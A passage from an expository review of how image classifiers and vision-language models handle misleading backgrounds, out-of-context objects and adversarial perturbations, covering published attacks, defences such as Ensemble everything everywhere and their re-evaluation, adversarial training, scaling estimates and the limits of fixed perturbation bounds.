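*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) tested how much it helps to include training pictures that break the usual link between object and background, using four breeds of dog and six backgrounds, such as snow and desert. In one version, nine in ten training pictures of each breed had that breed's usual background, and the rest had a background that all the breeds shared. All the methods for reducing reliance on backgrounds performed about equally well in this version, but some did much worse in another where the link between breed and background stayed largely intact. Several large general-purpose models were competitive with methods designed for the task, so broad training seems to help.

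### Vision-language models and unexpected objects

Vision-language models can also miss objects that don't belong in a scene. In one example from *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 found the computer mouse in a picture of an office but missed a prominent train. In a picture of a baseball field, it reported a ball that wasn't there.

Li and colleagues asked four models, including GPT-5, 50 questions about whether a picture contained a particular object. Half the objects were present and fitted the scene, and the other half were absent and didn't fit. They then asked about different objects in the same pictures, this time present ones that didn't fit and absent ones that did. The models' F1 scores, which combine how many objects a model finds with how often its reports are right, fell from between 96 and 100 to about 60.

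This overstates how much of the problem is due to context. Using the same pictures keeps the scene constant, but the new question is about a different object, which may be smaller or harder to see. With only 50 questions, the results could also be off by more than ten points.

In a larger test with 2,000 questions, GPT-5 scored 79, and the best model, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 80. GPT-5 missed objects that were present more often than it reported absent ones. For the questions about present objects, Li and colleagues considered only objects that covered less of the picture than most, gave GPT-5 the names of the larger objects, and kept the smaller ones that it did not expect to be there. The test may therefore be unusually hard for GPT-5. Choosing smaller objects also matters because people depend most on context to recognize them. Li and colleagues checked 300 questions by hand and found errors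 in only 2%, so people with enough time can evidently find the answers.

*Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) also found that the scene helped several models identify an object that belonged in it and distracted them from one that didn't. People show the same pattern, so being influenced by context doesn't by itself distinguish models from people. They may differ in how much context still influences them when the object is clear.

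Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, asked models to count parts of altered familiar things, such as the stripes on an Adidas-like logo with a fourth stripe added. Although the objects were plainly visible, the models were right only 17% of the time on average. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, which Vo and colleagues describe as nearly doubling it, so the baseline for that comparison must have been somewhat higher than 17%. The background was therefore only part of the problem. A familiar logo can suggest three stripes even with nothing around it.

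*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that most tests measure overall errors without separating answers based on the object from those based on the background. A model that labels a cow on a pasture "cow" could be using the animal or the pasture.

### Which evidence belongs to the object

A background can mislead a network because that background usually appears with a different object. It is more puzzling that one object can change the label a network gives to another far away. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, pasted an elephant into a photograph of a living room and moved it around. They tested object detectors, networks that draw a box around each object and label it. In some positions, the detector missed the elephant or labeled it a chair. In others, it stopped detecting a cup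 or a book elsewhere in the room, or changed a chair's label to "couch".

They then moved pasted objects across 29 photographs and counted the positions that changed the detection of any original object. By a fairly loose standard, 21% of positions did. The figure fell to 4.5% when they counted only cases where the pasted object covered none of the originals. Unlike the one-pixel attack, these changes required no search for a harmful position.

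Biederman and colleagues found no such effect in people. A sofa floating over a street was hard to detect, but it didn't make a normally placed fire hydrant in the same scene harder to detect. In Biederman's earlier experiments, however, rearranging most of a scene did make the remaining objects harder to recognise. The comparison is also uneven because Rosenfeld and colleagues counted every change to any object, while Biederman and colleagues compared average error rates, which could hide a large effect in a few scenes.

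A detector labelled a partly hidden cat "zebra", and Rosenfeld and colleagues traced the error by removing parts of the picture. Blacking out everything outside the cat's bounding box didn't correct the label. Blacking out the rest of the box as well, so that only the cat remained, changed the label to "cat". When they then filled the area outside the box with random noise, the label became "dog". The detector was combining evidence from the cat with evidence from its surroundings, even when the box was correct.

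CRTNet avoids part of this problem because the experimenter gives it the object's location. The people in those experiments also saw a box around the object. In everyday vision there is no box, so people have to work out which parts of the scene belong together.

A far-off speck poses the same problem as a misleading background, because the system has to determine whether the evidence is relevant to the object. Suppose a speck in the pasture makes the background look entirely like a place for seals, so that the estimate for "cow" based on the background drops from 98% to 0%. With fixed weights, the probability of "cow" for the close cow falls from 96.5% to 47.5%, and the answer changes to "seal". With varying weights, it falls only from 95.3% to 85.5%, and the answer remains "cow".

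This doesn't protect against a speck on the cow itself. Suppose the speck lowers the object's estimate from 95% to 0% but leaves the weights unchanged. The probability of "cow" then falls to 49% with fixed weights and to 9.8% with varying ones. A system that gives more weight to a clear object than to its background must also distinguish a speck on the object from the object itself.

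## Whether human-like features survive a determined attack

Networks with human-like features have resisted some attacks and failed against others. The simulated visual cortex, for example, protected a network against very faint changes but hardly against changes of eight brightness levels. A stronger attack may make larger changes, or it may be better at finding changes that fool the network. A defence can make one kind of search fail without removing any of the pictures that would fool the network.

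If a designer multiplies all of a network's scores by 100 before softmax turns them into probabilities, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for "dog", "cat" and "ship" become 200, 100 and 0, and the computer rounds the probability of "dog" to exactly 1. Small changes to the picture no longer affect that probability, so an attack that tries to lower it step by step can't tell which changes help. But multiplying the scores doesn't change which one is highest, so the same pictures still fool the network. An attacker who has a copy of the network and knows about the multiplication can divide the scores by 100 and continue the attack.

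Researchers call this effect gradient masking, because attackers use the gradient to calculate how to change each pixel. An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence it targets. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that tests without adaptive attacks are of very limited use. It applies this to comparisons between people and machines as well as to security, since both depend on knowing how badly a network can fail.

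### Perturbations that survive a change of size

In *Robust adversarial inputs*, published by OpenAI in July 2017, Athalye responded to a claim that self-driving cars would be hard to trick because they see objects at many sizes and angles. He began with a picture of a cat, altered so that a convolutional network called Inception v3 labelled it "desktop computer". Enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.002 restored the label "tabby cat". On a picture 300 pixels wide, that adds just over half a pixel to the width.

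He then searched for a perturbation that would work at many sizes at once. If x is the original picture and s is a randomly chosen size, the search looks for the altered picture x′ that maximises

average over s of ln p(target label | x′ resized to s),

while keeping x′ close to x. Suppose one perturbation gives "desktop computer" a probability of 99% at the original size but 1% when the picture is a tenth larger, and another gives it 70% at both sizes. The first has an average of (ln 0.99 + ln 0.01)/2, or −2.31, and the second has an average of ln 0.7, or −0.36. The search prefers the second, which fools the network at both sizes. A program can't try every size, so it draws some at random and averages over those.

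The resulting picture fooled the network at every size in the chosen range, even when Athalye altered only the cat's pixels. He also averaged over random rotations, shifts and noise to make a picture that fooled the network despite all of these changes. This was only a demonstration, but it shows that looking at a picture in several sizes does not protect a network from an attacker who expects it. A one-pixel attack could use the same method by scoring each candidate pixel on several resized copies of the picture.

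### A defence modelled on eye movements

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed a defence that combines several image sizes with other ideas from human vision. They point out that the eyes make tiny movements even while resting between jumps. The smallest of these movements cover about 2 minutes of arc, enough to shift the image on the retina by at least one of the eye's "pixels". They suggest that these movements make human vision more robust.

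Fort and Lakshminarayanan's network receives four copies of a CIFAR picture at once, reduced to widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels and then enlarged back to 32. Each copy also gets random noise, a shift of up to three pixels, and small changes of contrast and colour. When an attack makes the final layer classify a picture of a dog as a car, earlier layers still mostly represent a dog, so the researchers also trained a small classifier on each of several layers and combined the predictions.

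Their method, CrossMax, is meant to keep one badly fooled layer from overriding the rest, which could happen if the scores were simply averaged. It first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, so that the highest-scoring label in every layer has a score of 0. It then makes a similar adjustment for each label across the layers, which changes nothing in the invented example below. Finally, it takes each label's third-highest score across the layers.

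| | "Dog" | "Car" |
|---|---|---|
| Each of four layers that still represent a dog | 4 | 1 |
| One fooled layer | 0 | 20 |
| Average of the five layers | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Third-highest score after the adjustments | 0 | −3 |

The average gives "car", while CrossMax gives "dog". To change the answer, an attacker has to fool several layers at once.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the defence with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Each attack could change a pixel value by up to 8/255, or eight brightness levels. They reported 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. With some adversarial training, accuracy rose to 78% and 51%, about five and nine percentage points above the best published results. When they removed the limit on changes, the attacked pictures began to resemble the target class. They took this to support their hypothesis that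 a model is robust if the attacks on it look meaningful to people.

Jie Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, retrained the network with its public code and attacked it again. The public version was somewhat weaker than the one in the original paper, but AutoAttack gave similar results. They then adapted the attack to the defence in stages. Rows four to six of the table each add a step to the attack in the row above.

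| Accuracy of the ensemble | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| A longer attack that follows the gradient | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Designed on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaged over the random noise and shifts | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and a different measure of error | 11.3% | 13.8% |
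| Combined with a second adaptive attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The largest drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from designing the changes to the pictures without CrossMax. CrossMax had mainly made effective changes harder to find, and changes designed without it still worked when it was switched back on. The next step is the averaging that Athalye used in 2017. With only 100 test pictures for each collection, the final figures could be off by six or seven points, but an error of that size is far too small to make the original claim true.

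A simple check would have exposed the problem earlier. Zhang and colleagues retrained the last layer so that every picture had a nearby altered version with a different label. The original attack should have found one every time, but it succeeded on only 60% of pictures.

Fort found a serious error in the first version of the re-evaluation and explains it in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025). The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the limit of eight levels from the previous round's result instead of from the original picture. After four rounds, some pixels had changed by about 30 levels, and after 20 they could have changed by 160. The figures in the table come from the corrected version. Fort also reports a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a larger ensemble that uses all 54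 layers of its network. Nobody else appears to have checked that figure, and it is still far below 48%.

Fort's hypothesis about meaningful attacks also did badly. Attacks on robust networks tend to look meaningful, but Zhang and colleagues point out that meaningful-looking attacks don't imply robustness, since this ensemble had them and little robustness. Other human-like designs call for the same caution. The developmental visual diet and VITO, the network trained on video, made their gains on random damage or against very weak attacks. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, could not run AutoAttack on seven networks with a simulated visual cortex because the design altered or masked the gradients. They suspect that earlier studies overestimated these networks' robustness.

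### Training on attacked pictures

Adversarial training has held up much better. If θ stands for all the numbers in a network's filters, x for a picture, y for its correct label and δ for a perturbation, the aim is to find

minimum over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ of loss(x + δ, y) ],

where δ may change each value by at most 8/255. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The inner maximum is the attacker's task and the outer minimum is the trainer's.

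In practice, an attack approximates the inner maximum. It typically takes ten steps, each of which moves every pixel two levels in the direction that increases the loss, but never past the limit. With a limit of eight levels, a pixel that starts at 100 and keeps moving up goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108, then stays there. The trainer adjusts the filters to lower the loss on the attacked picture, then repeats the process with another picture.

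Ordinary training and adversarial training can prefer different filters, as in this invented example.

| | Loss on the original picture | Worst loss within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Filters A | 0.1 | 5.0 |
| Filters B | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Ordinary training selects A, which gives the correct label a probability of 90% on the original picture but less than 1% on the attacked one. Adversarial training selects B, where the probabilities are 67% and 41%. Real networks show a similar loss of confidence. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that robust networks give the label a probability of about 60 to 70% on CIFAR-10 pictures they classify correctly, whereas ordinary networks often give it 95% or more.

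The gain in robustness is large. An ordinary network in the same study was 94.8% accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures and 0% accurate under AutoAttack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a network that scored 93.7% on unaltered pictures and 73.7% under AutoAttack, a record at the time. On ImageNet, where attacks can usually change each colour value by at most four levels, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* lists four strong networks. The best, a large transformer called Swin-L, scored 79.7% on unaltered pictures and 62.3% under AutoAttack. In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues still judged networks to be nowhere near as robust as human vision.

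Adversarial training also takes a lot of computation and data. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that ten attack steps make each round of training take about nine times as much computation, and their best network needed 500 million training pictures, most of them from image generators. The protection applies mainly to the kind of change used in training. A one-pixel attack changes its pixel by about 130 levels, far beyond a limit of eight, so these scores do not measure how often it would succeed.

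### Whether scale can finish the job

Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how far larger networks and training sets could raise robustness. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated pictures, and fitted the results with a formula. For training pictures of the highest possible quality, it is

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. The first two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, but E stays the same. The formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%. Even matching people, at about the same level, would take roughly 10³⁰ calculations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024.

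To find out why there might be such a ceiling, three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled the team's best network. The team counted a picture as valid if one person named its original class with high confidence, or if two of the four observers named it at any confidence. By this standard, 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network. Most of the other invalid pictures were too ambiguous to name.

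If people would have named all the other attacked pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. Leaving out the invalid pictures raises the network's score from 73.7% to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%. The match between the human estimate and the predicted ceiling may be a coincidence, because the human estimate depends on which network the attack targeted. There were also few observers, all members of the research team. But their accuracy was about 25% higher on the unaltered versions of the same pictures, so the small size of CIFAR-10 pictures doesn't explain all their mistakes.

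Fort describes a similar effect with the multi-scale ensemble. When he showed a lecture audience two pictures altered by at most eight levels and a short list of labels, most people called a house a road and a sea a mountain, as the network had. Two selected pictures are weak evidence of how common this is, but they support the sceptics' point that an attack on a more human-like network can also affect people. They also raise a problem for the benchmark, which counts the network as wrong whenever its label changes, even if people would now agree with the new label.

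### Ignoring changes that matter

A network can also fail by keeping its answer when the picture has really changed. This is unavoidable for a network that never changes its answer when an attacker can shift each pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker can then turn any picture a uniform middle grey. The network would have to give the grey picture the same label as a 3 and the same label as a 5, so it would have to give every digit the same label.

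Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that real networks have this problem at a slightly lower limit. They studied a network for handwritten digits that was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer on 87% of test digits if no pixel changed by more than 0.4. They then looked for changes within that limit that would alter what people saw.

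The researchers' program searched the training set for the image most similar to a given digit but of a different class, allowing for small shifts and rotations. It then altered the original digit to look more like that image. One of the researchers also altered digits by hand in an editor that enforced the limit on changes. Forty people labelled the results. More than 70% of the raters agreed on a new digit for 37% of the automatic alterations and 88% of the manual ones. The network agreed with people on only 60% of the automatic alterations and 12% of the manual ones, and guessing at random among ten digits would give about 10%.

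The guarantee was mathematically correct, but it ensured that the network would keep its original answer, which was no longer right. Tramèr and colleagues also found that more robust networks matched people's answers less often on such pictures. They used digits because researchers had achieved robustness to such large changes only on digits. The limits for photographs are far smaller, at 4/255 or 8/255, but the invalid CIFAR-10 pictures suggest that the same problem can begin at 8/255.

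In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (July 2026), Borji studied pictures that people can no longer recognise as anything. The attack must change a picture by at least a certain L2 size while trying to keep the network's label the same, whereas a normal attack tries to alter the label with a small change. The table shows how five people and a ResNet-18 did on CIFAR-10 pictures, with ordinary random noise for comparison.

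| L2 size of the change | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, chosen change | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| People, chosen change | 85% | 88% | 63% | 37% | 9% | 8% |
| People, random noise | 85% | 81% | 50% | 44% | 8% | 5% |

At the two largest sizes, people answered "cannot tell" about 80% of the time. The network couldn't choose that option, but it gave its answer a probability of almost 100%. This pilot had only 12 to 23 answers per size for the chosen changes, so the exact percentages are very uncertain, though the gap at the largest sizes is too wide to be chance. The pilot doesn't show that the chosen changes hid the objects better than random noise did.

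Adversarial training did not help. A network that resisted 45% of ordinary attacks kept its label on the unrecognisable pictures as reliably as an undefended one. Both failed completely, so this failure, unlike the one with digits, can't be a side effect of making networks robust.

Borji also tried to detect the altered pictures. One detector compared the network's internal features for each picture with its features for normal pictures, and flagged 100% of the altered ones. When the attacker also minimised the detector's measurement, the detection rate fell to 0%, and the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time. The attack also evaded a copy of the detector built from different data, so an attacker needs to know only what kind of detector is in use.

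### Whether more human-like models are more secure

Hoak and colleagues looked for a general link between human-likeness and robustness in 118 models. They took scores from Brain-Score, a library of 106 tests that compare models with primate brain recordings, human behaviour or engineering standards. They then measured the models' accuracy under AutoAttack.

The link was weak. Average similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13% of the differences in robustness. Average similarity to human behaviour explained 7% against the weakest attack and no statistically significant share against the stronger ones. The engineering tests, such as coping with reduced contrast, explained up to 27%.

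Some individual tests predicted robustness well, especially those involving texture and shape. Hoak and colleagues describe the successful tests as measuring a preference for texture, but models that classify by shape score higher on several of them, so the results fit better with Doshi and colleagues' finding that adversarial training increases shape bias. The attacks changed each pixel by at most one brightness level. That was enough to reveal differences in robustness among ordinary models, but the models might rank differently under changes of eight levels.

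*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* tested the link in the other direction, from robustness to human-like vision. An image generator produced 1,008 pictures on which two adversarially trained networks confidently disagreed, one answering "lion", for example, and the other "golden retriever". Sixty people chose between the same two labels without a time limit. Each of the four networks matched people's choices about 50% of the time, while the majority choice of other people matched a person's choice about 86% of the time.

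The four networks had to average 50% agreement with people, because when two networks disagree on a two-way choice, exactly one of them matches the person. The result therefore shows only that none of the four was clearly more human-like than the others. A fairer comparison used 17 robust networks that had played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Robust networks evidently share some, but not all, of people's category boundaries.

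Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for the remaining gap. They adjusted images of random noise until a network assigned them to a class such as "cat" with more than 90% confidence, then measured how many independent directions the resulting pictures varied in. For an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, they varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of one class varied in only about 10 to 20. If the pictures a network classifies as cats extend in almost every direction, a photograph of a dog is never far from one of them, and a small change can turn it into a picture the network classifies as a cat.

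Across 18 networks, those whose accepted pictures varied in fewer directions were more robust, but even the most robust accepted pictures that varied in far more directions than photographs do. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference between networks and people, because people also recognize a cat in sketches and in photographs with faint noise on every pixel, which a set of clean photographs leaves out.

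### Why no fixed limit works

All these tests need a rule for which changes a network should ignore, usually a limit on the size of the change. Tramèr and colleagues show why no such limit can match human judgement. They replaced the bird in a photograph of a goldfinch with a pineapple, a change with an L2 size of 19. When they instead added random noise of the same size to the original, the goldfinch was still easy to recognise. A network can therefore meet a limit below 19 and still fail on the noisy goldfinch, while a limit above 19 requires it to label the pineapple a goldfinch.

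The number of changed pixels doesn't determine whether an image still shows the same thing. In one example, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5, but 20 specks scattered over the background would presumably leave it a 3. Changing a single pixel leaves the content of most photographs intact, but a defence limited to such changes protects against little besides the one-pixel attack.

A better measure of distance would have to place every picture that people call a goldfinch closer to a given goldfinch picture than any picture they call something else. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as building a classifier that always agrees with people, because a program with the measure could label any new picture by finding the nearest labelled example. Researchers can do without a measure by asking people to check each altered picture, as Bartoldson and colleagues did.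 But those judgements cover only the pictures that one attack has already produced, and a new attack or network will produce others.
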